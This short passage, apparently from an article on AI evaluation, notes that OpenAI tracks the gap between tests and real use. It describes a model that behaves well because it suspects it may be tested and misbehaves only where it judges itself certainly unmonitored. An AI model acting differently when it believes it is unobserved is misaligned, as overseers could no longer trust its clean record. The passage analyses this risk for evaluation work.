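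Records of real use can help, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. But a model that often treats its situation as a possible test may do so during ordinary work too, and behave well for that reason. Its record would then show no misbehavior until it encountered a situation that it treated as certainly unmonitored.
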